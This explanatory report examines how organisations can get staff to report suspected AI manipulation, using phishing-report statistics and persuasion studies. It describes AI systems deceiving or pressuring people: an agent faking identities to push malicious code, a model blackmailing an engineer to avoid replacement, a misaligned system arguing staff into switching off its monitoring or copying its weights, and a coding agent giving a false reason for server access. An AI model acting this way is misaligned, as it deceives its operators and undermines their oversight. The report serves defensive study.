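# Getting people to report suspected AI manipulation instead of hiding their mistakes

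## What would people be reporting, and why does it matter whether they do?

Many organisations now use AI systems as agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or moving data as well as answering questions. An organisation that uses such a system in its work is a deployer, whether or not it built the system. A person who runs, supervises or approves the system's work there is an operator. Agents commonly stop before a risky step and wait for an operator's permission, and the operator often decides based on what the agent has written about the task. If that text is false, as it can be, the operator who gave permission may be the only person able to notice, and telling anyone means admitting a bad decision.

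AI manipulation occurs when an AI system deceives or pressures a person, or exploits their biases, to get them to do something they would not do if well informed, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition doesn't require intent because intent is hard to establish. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) traces the competing definitions to four concepts (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), finds no consensus, and concludes that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Employees have no way to tell whether manipulation was intended, so hardly anyone could file a report if it had to show intent.

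*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and arguments they can weigh, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information to bypass their capacity to weigh them. On this account, the process of manipulation is harmful in itself, even if the attempt fails or the decision turns out well, so an employee can have something worth reporting when nothing has gone wrong. Employees may also be slow to notice manipulation. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most dangerous and effective kind works without the target fully realising how or why their judgement is shifting.

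Anomalous model behaviour is a wider category. It covers anything an AI system does that its user or operator did not ask for or expect, and that may signal a fault, an attack or a wrong goal. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it scraped the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. The assistant did not need to fool anyone to do this. But employees would find the two categories hard to tell apart, so an organisation that accepted only reports of confirmed manipulation would be asking its staff to finish the investigation before they reported.

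A case from August 2026 comes close to an operator's situation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an agent in its cybersecurity tests had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. Alspach (2026), who quotes the disclosure in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, stresses that nobody had told the agent to deceive people. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on models from both companies took unauthorised actions online in the institute's evaluation. The case differs from an employee's situation in that the maintainer was dealing with what looked like strangers on the internet, not a tool they use every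 day.

### Incentives, persuasion and deception

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways an AI system might manipulate the staff around it into three types. The paper considers a misaligned system, one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, running inside the company that develops it. Such a system would have reason to target employees because they still make the final decisions about what it may do.

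Incentivisation changes what the employee stands to gain or lose, through bribes or threats. In one of their scenarios, a system learns compromising information about an employee, perhaps because the employee confided in it, and blackmails them to obtain higher privileges. There is some experimental evidence for this. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. The victim of a threat knows what is happening, but reporting it may expose the secret they are being threatened with.

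In persuasion, the AI uses arguments to change an employee's beliefs or values. These arguments may offer reasons that at least look valid, or they may exploit social, emotional or cognitive biases. Suppose a research team hesitates to switch off the monitoring of an AI assistant with a good record. In the paper's version, the assistant replies, "Every day we delay could mean preventable suffering", and points to its past helpfulness. A researcher who agrees believes they have advanced safety, so they don't think they have anything to confess. If anyone reports the incident, it will probably be a colleague.

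Deception means giving the employee a false belief, either by stating something untrue or by leaving out what they needed to know. For example, a system might get access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) by claiming to be running a safety evaluation. The employee may discover the deception later, when a fact turns up that doesn't fit what they believed. Dassanayake and colleagues note that a single attempt often mixes several types of manipulation.

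This taxonomy is broader than some definitions of manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues include both coercion and rational persuasion, while Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion as separate and contrast rational persuasion with manipulation. The breadth causes few problems for reporting. A threatened employee needs somewhere to report the threat whether or not it counts as manipulation, and an honest argument that survives scrutiny gives no reason to file a report.

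The account of the threat is partly a forecast. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that misaligned systems would probably attempt manipulation, and that within a few years these attempts would probably succeed against companies without targeted defences. They say success could let a system escape human control, for instance by getting an employee to help copy its weights to an outside server. In July 2025 they conceded that models at the time probably could not sustain a real-world campaign, but Akbulut and colleagues have since shown a model changing people's beliefs and behaviour in experiments. Reports are worth collecting even without the risk of escape, because a report is useful if it records just one false reason and one permission that should not have been granted.

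### An engineer and a coding agent

For example, an engineer at a software company might use a coding agent that the company has licensed and told its staff to use. The agent asks for permission to run commands on the production servers, which host the live product, and says the tests cannot run otherwise. The engineer agrees and picks the option that stops the agent from asking again. The next day a colleague mentions running the same tests without that access, so the agent's reason now looks false. Nothing has broken, and the engineer cannot tell whether the agent made an error, followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file, or was acting on some wrong goal.

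The company's records would show an ordinary approval. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, lists what a deployer can export from each session. Each permission decision is recorded with the time, the name of the tool, the answer (accept or reject), the source of that answer, and details that identify the session and user. One source value means the user chose "Yes" for the time being, and another means the user chose "Yes" and asked for no further prompts. In an interactive session, later actions that match the saved rule carry a different value, which means the software decided automatically. The engineer's single click would therefore be followed by many actions that no human looked at.

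None of these fields records the reason for the approval. The export also redacts the text of the agent's replies unless an administrator turns it on, and even then the event for replies omits the model's reasoning. Anthropic's equivalent page for Cowork, an agent in its desktop application, lists the user's email address, the tool, the decision and its source. That export always includes user prompts and tool details, but the page lists no event for the agent's replies.

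A deployer that keeps full transcripts can at least recover the agent's words. But the transcripts won't show that the engineer believed the stated reason, did not check it, and would otherwise have refused. Someone must also have a reason to open that transcript among thousands. Zeltser's *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* calls for engineering work to close this gap, and warns that investigators will attribute AI-driven decisions to employees until they can see what the agent suggested.

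Security specialists already count this among the main dangers of agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of ten risks from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. One is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", and the paper says that confident, polished explanations have misled operators into approving harmful actions. It names an incident for six of the ten risks, but not for this one. Such cases may be rare, or the people involved may have said nothing or never found out.

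If the engineer speaks up, the company can withdraw the permission, review what the agent did with it overnight, and ask whether other staff were given the same false reason. It can also tell the system's developer. Without the report, the access stays open and remains logged as a human choice.

### The AI system as an insider

Organisations have long worried about trusted people turning against them, and in *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply that experience to AI. They define a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could harm it, and argue that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". In one of their scenarios, which is close to the engineer's, an AI system persuades a systems manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its assigned tasks otherwise.

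The comparison with human insiders works well for access. Human employees accumulate permissions as they change roles, and AI systems often start with more because organisations deploy them to process large volumes of data. Martin and Mercer expect an AI insider to be harder to catch than a person because it works faster, behaves in ways humans find strange, and has probably been trained on every known insider case. The comparison works less well for intent. A human insider may act knowingly or unwittingly, whereas an AI system's "intent" might lie in its design, in its instructions, or in behaviour that nobody built in. Martin and Mercer are sceptical of talk about scheming models and think it unlikely that a system would turn hostile merely because it faced decommissioning. The blackmail results that Dassanayake and colleagues cite are evidence against that view, at least in simulation.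 Whichever side is right about intent, the engineer sees the same false statement.

Human and AI insiders differ most in accountability. A person can be dismissed or prosecuted, but nobody has settled whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable, or who should answer in its place. The engineer therefore knows that, of the two parties to the approval, only they can be disciplined. Martin and Mercer list reporting channels among the defences against both kinds of insider, but a channel that works for reporting suspicions about a colleague may not work for someone who must first admit their own part in what happened. Martin and Mercer also call the evidence on both human and AI insider risk "flimsy".

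### Reporting a tool, an employer or oneself

A bystander report comes from someone who noticed a problem but did nothing wrong. The colleague who ran the tests could make one, as could an engineer who found the agent's request odd and refused it. A self-incriminating report reveals the reporter's own mistake or breach of a rule, and it is the only kind the engineer who said yes can make. Failed attempts are usually witnessed by bystanders, but successful ones usually involve someone with something to hide, so a company that hears only from bystanders will know very little about the attempts that work.

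Reporting suspected manipulation also differs from whistleblowing. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing by an employer or by people who work there, sometimes to a regulator or the press, and the employer may want it kept quiet. The engineer's report is about a tool, and a sensible employer wants to receive it. The engineer fears being blamed for the approval, and laws that protect whistleblowers may not address that. The two kinds of report can overlap. If managers already knew that the agent invented reasons and they still told staff to carry on, a report about the AI is also a report about the managers.

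### The nearest evidence

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In simulated phishing, an organisation sends fake phishing emails to its own staff to see who clicks and who reports. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of one large company through 15 months of such tests. The company recorded who clicked, who typed in a password and who enabled the small programs inside an attachment, and it gave staff an email button for reporting anything suspicious. The researchers treated the workforce as a collective sensor that could reveal a new attack within minutes of its launch. Automatic and manual checks handled triage, the first sorting of reports into those that need a person's attention and those that do not. Because the company knew who had received each fake email,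 it could also calculate the report rate, which is the share of people exposed to a suspicious message or event who report it. This is the closest evidence on AI manipulation at work, because in both cases a plausible request causes the harm and the person who fell for it must decide whether to admit it.

Aviation and hospitals have the longest experience of getting people to admit their mistakes. A just culture is a policy that does not punish honest mistakes, especially reported ones, but still punishes recklessness and intentional harm. The EU (2014) included this policy in its regulation on reporting safety events in civil aviation, under which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Reportable occurrences include events that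 could endanger an aircraft if nobody corrected them, so a near miss counts. Some schemes add a sanction waiver, which is an advance promise, under stated conditions, not to penalise people for breaches they report. Such schemes ask people to describe their own errors to someone with power over their career, as the engineer would have to do.

Neither comparison fits exactly. A phishing email comes from an outsider, and companies teach their staff to distrust it, whereas the employer chose the AI system and told people to trust it. Zeltser points out that people already consider the system credible when it gives them advice, and that nobody who works with such tools all day can stay suspicious of them. This could make reporting easier or harder. The engineer can say, with some justification, that the company vouched for the agent, which makes the admission less shameful. But reporting also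 means criticizing a product that management bought and perhaps championed.

An email is also a single item that an employee can forward with one click. Manipulation by an AI system may build up over many exchanges with several people, and Dassanayake and colleagues warn that it can look just like helpful assistance. The engineer could point to one false sentence, but someone whom an assistant had gradually persuaded over a month might not be able to. The engineer also may not have broken any rule, if granting access was part of the job, and a promise to waive penalties for breaches means little to someone who is unsure whether they committed one.

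When few reports come in, a company that deploys AI systems cannot tell whether there was little to report or whether people kept quiet, because it does not know how often those systems have misled its staff. Phishing tests avoid this problem because the company wrote the emails and knows how many it sent.

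## Can people tell when an AI is manipulating them?

In experiments on AI persuasion, as in phishing tests, researchers know whom they targeted, and they can also ask those people what they noticed. People can only report attempts they notice, so if one employee in five notices an attempt, at most one in five will report it, even if the company removes every fear of blame.

### What people notice

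*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most direct test. In an online bookshop, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a Kindle book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search page ranked those books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, about the rate expected by chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose one, 61.2% did.

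The researchers then surveyed participants on whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Among those whose chatbot had pushed sponsored books, 22.3% said yes, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were in fact sponsored. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share who said yes fell to 14.6%.

It is unclear whether operators would be better at noticing manipulation. The survey asked a pointed question, and nobody asks an engineer one after a routine approval. But an engineer who knows the servers well is better placed to spot a bad reason, and has more reason to be careful, than a reader choosing a cheap book. The people who noticed may also have been the ones who resisted, in which case noticing would be even rarer among those who gave in and have a mistake to report.

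Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recorded what people mention unprompted. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and had them discuss the decision with an AI adviser. One version of the adviser was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the adviser's instructions offered it 100 points if the user ended up preferring the harmful option it was promoting, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.

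The plain manipulative adviser and the one that also used tactics each moved people to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of the people who talked to the plain adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose adviser also used tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. The tactics did not increase harmful choices, but they seem to have made people more suspicious in the financial scenarios. An AI system with a wrong goal may therefore be just as effective without tactics that make people suspicious.

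Suspicion was rare but seldom misplaced. Nobody suspected the neutral adviser in the financial scenarios and 2.5% did in the emotional ones, though each group had only about 40 people. In a workplace where nearly all AI advice is honest, even a 2.5% rate of false suspicion could produce more mistaken reports than correct ones.

Phishing has a similar problem. *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, by Burda, Allodi and colleagues, cites a 2022 study by Kersten and colleagues as evidence that staff report believable phishing emails less often than crude ones, because the believable ones are harder to detect. Burda and colleagues' interviewees said they were keener to report convincing emails, but people can only do that once they recognize an email as phishing. A company that judges its AI systems by the reports it receives will mostly learn about clumsy attempts at manipulation, and may conclude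 that it faces no other kind.

### Hidden influence and open argument

The bookshop chatbot that concealed its aim got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, against 61.2% for the one that did not. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also found that covert influence was weak, in a much longer experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard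 deviations, or 21 points.

The main results measure how far opinions moved, not whether anyone noticed the slant, and the effect was so small that there may have been little to notice. The finding is reassuring about slow political influence through everyday chatbot use, but less so about the engineer's case. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, and it was working against opinions people already held. A coding agent can bring up the subject of access on its own, and the engineer probably has no settled view on it and only has to agree once.

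AI is strong at open persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly recruited online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. The fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation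 by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, and did not ask them to guess. But they asked whether the partner had "lied or made things up", and ran every message through an automated fact-checker. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

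The most important result for operators is that people in these conversations could not detect false reasons. An engineer who reads a permission request already knows that it comes from an AI and that the AI is asking for approval, but still needs to detect whether the reason it gives is false. The number of claims probably made this harder. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. An operator who receives one short reason for a request at least has a chance of checking it.

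### Why the thumbs-down button misses it

Many chatbots already let users complain with a thumbs-down button. Deployers may not find much manipulation among these complaints, because people tend to like the conversations in which an AI manipulates them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and outside researchers, is the largest study of real use. The researchers used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without reading users' data directly. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave a user with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values. This is broader than manipulation, because users often asked the AI to decide for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than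 one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A rating given right after the draft appeared could not have captured this later regret.

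Experiments on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) show the same pattern. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

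People may still trust an AI when they notice its flattery. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants judged AI advisers both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human ones, though their decisions about a donation did not differ. People can also rate an AI well when its content is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those who heard it debunked did, and they reported greater trust in AI.

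The rating button fails to catch manipulation because it records how a reply seemed at the time, and someone who believes a false reason sees nothing to complain about. Agreement, warmth and plenty of information also make a reply pleasant to read, whether or not it is honest. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to remove sycophancy as long as users prefer it, so the ratings may help preserve it.

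Large numbers of ratings may still provide a weak signal of manipulation. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, against 86.8% for the plain manipulative one and 78.9% for the manipulative one with tactics. The groups were so small that the widest gap amounts to about seven people. A deployer that compared thousands of ratings across versions of a tool might see a similar drop, but couldn't use it to identify which conversations to review, and slow or wrong answers would also lower the ratings.

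### Do warnings help?

If people miss manipulation because they are not looking for it, a warning might help. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns whether people resist influence rather than whether they notice it. In one version of the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than without the warning. They also scored detection as the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The warning and labels raised the average score from 17.9% to 35.1%, which is still low given that the labels showed participants which books were promoted.

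Other studies disagree about whether preparing people helps them resist AI persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote essays with biased text suggestions. Participants were unaware of the influence, and their opinions shifted even when researchers had warned them about the bias. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion on UK policy issues. One of its disclosure screens showed people the chatbot's exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also supports preparing people.

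A deployer could rarely give such a specific warning. The researchers knew what the chatbot was trying to do, whereas a company that suspected its coding agent of inventing reasons for access would presumably restrict the agent. A company can usually give staff only general advice to be careful, and none of these results is strong enough to justify basing reporting on that advice.

### Reporting events instead of manipulation

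An employee who cannot tell whether an AI has manipulated them may still be able to say what it did. An organisation could therefore ask for reports of particular events, such as an AI asking someone to keep something from colleagues, pressing for a quick decision, asking for wider access than the task seemed to need, or making a claim that proved false. The engineer from the earlier example could write that the agent said the tests needed production access, but that a colleague had run them without it. The engineer would not have to judge the agent's motives or say they had been fooled.

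Zeltser proposes something similar in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*. He argues that employees should contact security when an AI tool recommends something outside normal parameters or suggests bypassing a process, but he gives no trial data. None of the experiments described here tested such a list by giving it to people and counting their reports, so the case for using one is indirect, and it is stronger for some events on the list than for others.

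The best-supported sign of manipulation is a claim that proved false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. The AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the accurate AI 67% of the time and on the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants were poor judges of the AI, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the one that was always right (38%).

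Somebody has to check an AI's claims to find the false ones, but Zeltser cites a large survey in which 66% of respondents said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. AI systems also make many ordinary errors, so an organisation that asked people to report every false claim would receive many reports that had nothing to do with manipulation. It would do better to ask for reports of false claims that led someone to grant a permission, skip a check or change a decision.

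Urgency looks like a poor warning sign on its own. In a study by Sabour and colleagues, the best-equipped manipulative adviser used urgency in 3.0% of its replies in financial scenarios and 0.3% in emotional ones. It used fabricated information in 3.9% and 1.9%, respectively. Its most common tactic was making the user feel good, at 29.8% and 45.8%. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. A list of alarming behaviours that people associate with fraud would have missed most of this manipulation, and adding "the AI was pleasant" would not help, because ordinary assistants are pleasant too. These conversations were about purchases and personal problems, though, and an agent seeking permission for something before the end of the day might use urgency more often.

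Requests for wider access are easy to see, but agents routinely make them for good reasons, and the software already logs the decision. A report is still useful when it records the reason the agent gave, or when the request went beyond the task. Requests for secrecy should be much rarer in honest work, so a single one probably deserves a report, but these experiments don't measure how often a manipulative AI would make one.

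Such a list would not be hard to test. Researchers could repeat the bookshop experiment with a workplace task, ask half the participants whether the AI had manipulated them, and ask the other half which of the listed events had occurred. Checking the answers against the transcripts would show who was right and how often participants raised false alarms, which matters as much as how many attempts they caught. Trying a list in the meantime would take little effort.

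### Recognising it days later

People can recognize some of these events only later. The engineer had nothing to report until the colleague's remark the next day, and it may be weeks before other people learn the fact that exposes a false claim.

A phishing report loses much of its value when it is delayed. Burda and colleagues note that a significant share of victims fall for an attack within the first few hours, so a report that arrives after three days protects few coworkers from the same email. A late report about an AI system can be more useful than a late phishing report, because the system is still in use and may still hold the permission it was given.

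Late correction can also repair beliefs. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues reversed the AI's effect by correcting the false claims afterwards. Even without correction, persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But permissions do not fade, and the agent may still have access to the servers in the spring, when the engineer has forgotten its argument. A late report is most useful when it concerns something that remains in force, such as an access right, a changed setting or a piece of merged code. It is less useful when nobody can undo the action, though it may still lead investigators to other cases.

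People who recognise the influence late may not regret what they did. At the end of the bookshop experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the groups whose chatbot had used persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. An employee may similarly learn that the agent's reason was false and decide that they would have approved the request anyway. If the question on the form is whether the AI led them into a bad decision, they will answer no. The form should have a field for the false statement, which employees fill in whatever they now think of the decision.

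Organisations can help people recognise manipulation after the fact, rather than relying on chance remarks between colleagues. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study adjusted their trust once someone told them the right answers, and organisations that deploy AI can give similar feedback. When one person discovers that an agent's stated reason was false, the organisation can search its transcripts for the same reason and tell everyone who approved a request because of it. Some of them will then be able to report something they could not have noticed on their own.

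## How many people report, and why do the others stay silent?

Nobody seems to have measured how often employees report AI manipulation, so the closest figures come from simulated phishing. These figures are most useful when they separate people who fell for the message from people who did not, because only the first group has a mistake to admit.

### Report rates in simulated phishing

Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes a yearly data breach report using data from security firms, police forces and other contributors. In phishing tests that Verizon's partners ran during 2023, 20% of all users tested reported the fake email, as did 11% of those who clicked on it, according to Verizon's *Summary of Findings* (2024). Verizon counted the 20% per engagement, according to IT Brew's *With phishing, Verizon study shows a better self-report card*, so it is not the share of staff who ever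 report anything.

Suppose a company sends such a test to 1,000 people and 100 of them click. At Verizon's rates, about 200 people would report the email, but only 11 of them would be people who had clicked. The other 89 who clicked would say nothing. In a real phishing attack, the 189 reports from people who did not click would still alert the security team, which could then look up who else had received the email and check their accounts. But when an AI system misleads one operator in one session, there are no other recipients to report it. The 11% reporting rate among people who clicked is therefore probably the better guide to how often operators would report being misled by an AI.

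Reluctance to confess explains only part of the gap between the two rates. Some people who click never realise anything was wrong, and others may have nothing to report because the page they land on tells them it was a test. People also act quickly. Verizon puts the median time from opening the email to clicking at 21 seconds, with another 28 seconds to enter data, so someone who takes a minute to become suspicious may already have a mistake to admit.

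Verizon's 2025 report, as quoted by DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributed data, found that users with more recent training reported phishing about 21% of the time, against a base rate of 5%. The 5% is not evidence of a fall from the previous year's 20%, because the two reports divide people differently. Each round of training changed the click rate by only about 5% in relative terms, enough to lower a 10% click rate to 9.5%. Training may do more to make people report phishing than to stop them being fooled, although companies that frequently train their staff may also have easier reporting buttons or keener employees.

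Other studies found lower report rates. In *From Victims to Defenders*, Sun, Kokulu and colleagues cite one phishing test in which 93% of employees did not report the email, and another study in which 95% of phishing emails went unreported in the week after training. Researchers at a US university measured a report rate of 5.6%, and an ETH Zurich study found that 6% of deceived employees reported immediately. A deployer that has done nothing special to encourage reports should probably expect a rate closer to 5% than 20%.

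The available figures for 2026 cover clicks. Verizon (2026) found a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 simulated email campaigns, and close to 2% across 35 campaigns by phone or text message. In half of the email campaigns, 1.4% of people or fewer clicked. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) includes no report rate among its key findings, and a low click rate doesn't show whether the few people who click will report it. In a company of 1,000 people, 14 would click at a 1.4% rate, and one or two of them would report it at the 2024 reporting rate.

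### What employees say about reporting AI

Surveys of AI at work ask whether people would feel safe reporting, which is easier to measure than whether they actually report. The most relevant one comes from WRITER, a company that sells businesses a platform for running AI agents. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten felt unsafe telling their employer about such behaviour because they feared retaliation, but 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

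WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the sample as 1,200 executives and 1,200 non-technical employees who actively use AI at work. HRreview places them all in the UK, but WRITER's method note (2026) also lists the US, Ireland, France, Germany and the Benelux countries. The numbers may not apply to technical staff, such as the engineer with the coding agent, who were left out of the sample but often supervise the systems with the most access.

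The 30% is a share of all employees surveyed, including those who had never seen a harmful output, so it can't show how many of the 28% kept quiet about what they saw. The other 70% would not necessarily report either. Few employees have reason to fear retaliation for forwarding a suspicious email they did not click on, yet in Verizon's 2023 data about four in five of them did not forward it.

The executives were less wrong than they appear from the headline numbers. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, an executive who says that staff are generally comfortable is right about most of them. But an executive who believes this has no reason to help the rest, and will tend to take a lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong.

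HRreview also mentions a fear that has no counterpart in phishing. WRITER warned that pressure to embrace AI could keep employees quiet, because they might look resistant to innovation. The pressure shows up in WRITER's (2026) survey, which found that 60% of companies plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI. An employee who reports an AI tool that management has championed might risk their job even if they made no mistake, so this fear affects bystander reports as well as self-incriminating ones.

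WRITER has a commercial interest in these results, since it advertises agents fully supervised by a company's IT department, and executives who worry about unsupervised AI are its natural customers. A similar survey from someone with nothing to sell would help, but the question about retaliation is plain enough that we can probably take the answers roughly at face value.

### Hidden AI use

Some employees cannot report an AI system without revealing that they used it. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 2,037 working adults in the US for WalkMe, which sells AI software to large companies. In 2026, 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3%.

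WalkMe attributes the fall to workers becoming more comfortable with AI. If so, fewer of them have something to hide, which is good for reporting. But respondents were admitting something embarrassing, so the true shares may be higher, and the fall could also mean that people have become less candid. The survey doesn't test whether managers or colleagues would think less of someone who admitted using AI, but believing that they would is enough to keep people quiet.

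An analyst might submit a market report as their own work and later discover that an AI assistant invented one of the figures. Reporting the assistant would reveal that it wrote the document. If the analyst quietly corrects the figure instead, colleagues who rely on the same assistant won't hear about the error.

Underreporting is worse when using the AI tool is itself against the rules. In WRITER's survey, 16% of employees said they used AI systems their employer had explicitly banned, and more than a third had uploaded confidential information to public AI tools. According to Verizon's 2026 summary, 67% of users access AI services on work devices through non-company accounts, and 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier.

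Employees who use AI through private accounts may have broken a rule before the AI misled them, and their employer probably has no transcript of the conversation. So the company depends most on voluntary reports when employees have the most to lose by making them. Waiving sanctions for the bad decision but not for using a banned tool would do little for these employees.

### What moves the people who do report

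Burda and colleagues interviewed 49 employees of a European university about why they reported suspicious emails. The most common motive was protecting colleagues, mentioned by 34 people. Twenty-nine mentioned helping the university or its IT department, 24 protecting the university, and 18 protecting themselves. Ten spoke of a sense of responsibility, and five wanted to fight the hackers. Some reported emails they were unsure about to ask the IT department whether they were genuine.

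All 49 interviewees were unusually keen reporters. Over about two years, 1,460 people had emailed the university's reporting inbox, half of them only once or twice, whereas each interviewee had reported at least five times. They can explain why willing people keep reporting, but not why others stay silent. Most also seem to have been speaking as bystanders. One said of falling for phishing, "I don't, but others can", and it is more comfortable to report to protect other people than to report being fooled yourself.

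Asking people to protect their colleagues could still help persuade someone who has been fooled to come forward, because it gives them a reason unrelated to their own failure. Another interviewee imagined being sleepy one day and pressing the wrong link, and added that "it can happen to anyone". The appeal only works if people believe their colleagues face the same threat, which is obvious with phishing. But an employee whose AI assistant gave a false reason for a request may assume it was a one-off, so a deployer would need to tell staff that the same system is making requests to other people too.

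### Not noticing and not knowing how

An incentive is anything that changes what a person gains or loses by reporting, such as a prize or a promise not to punish. It can only influence people who know they have something to report and where to send it. A reward might encourage people who have not noticed any manipulation to look more closely, but it would also encourage false alarms and would not help them recognise a convincing lie.

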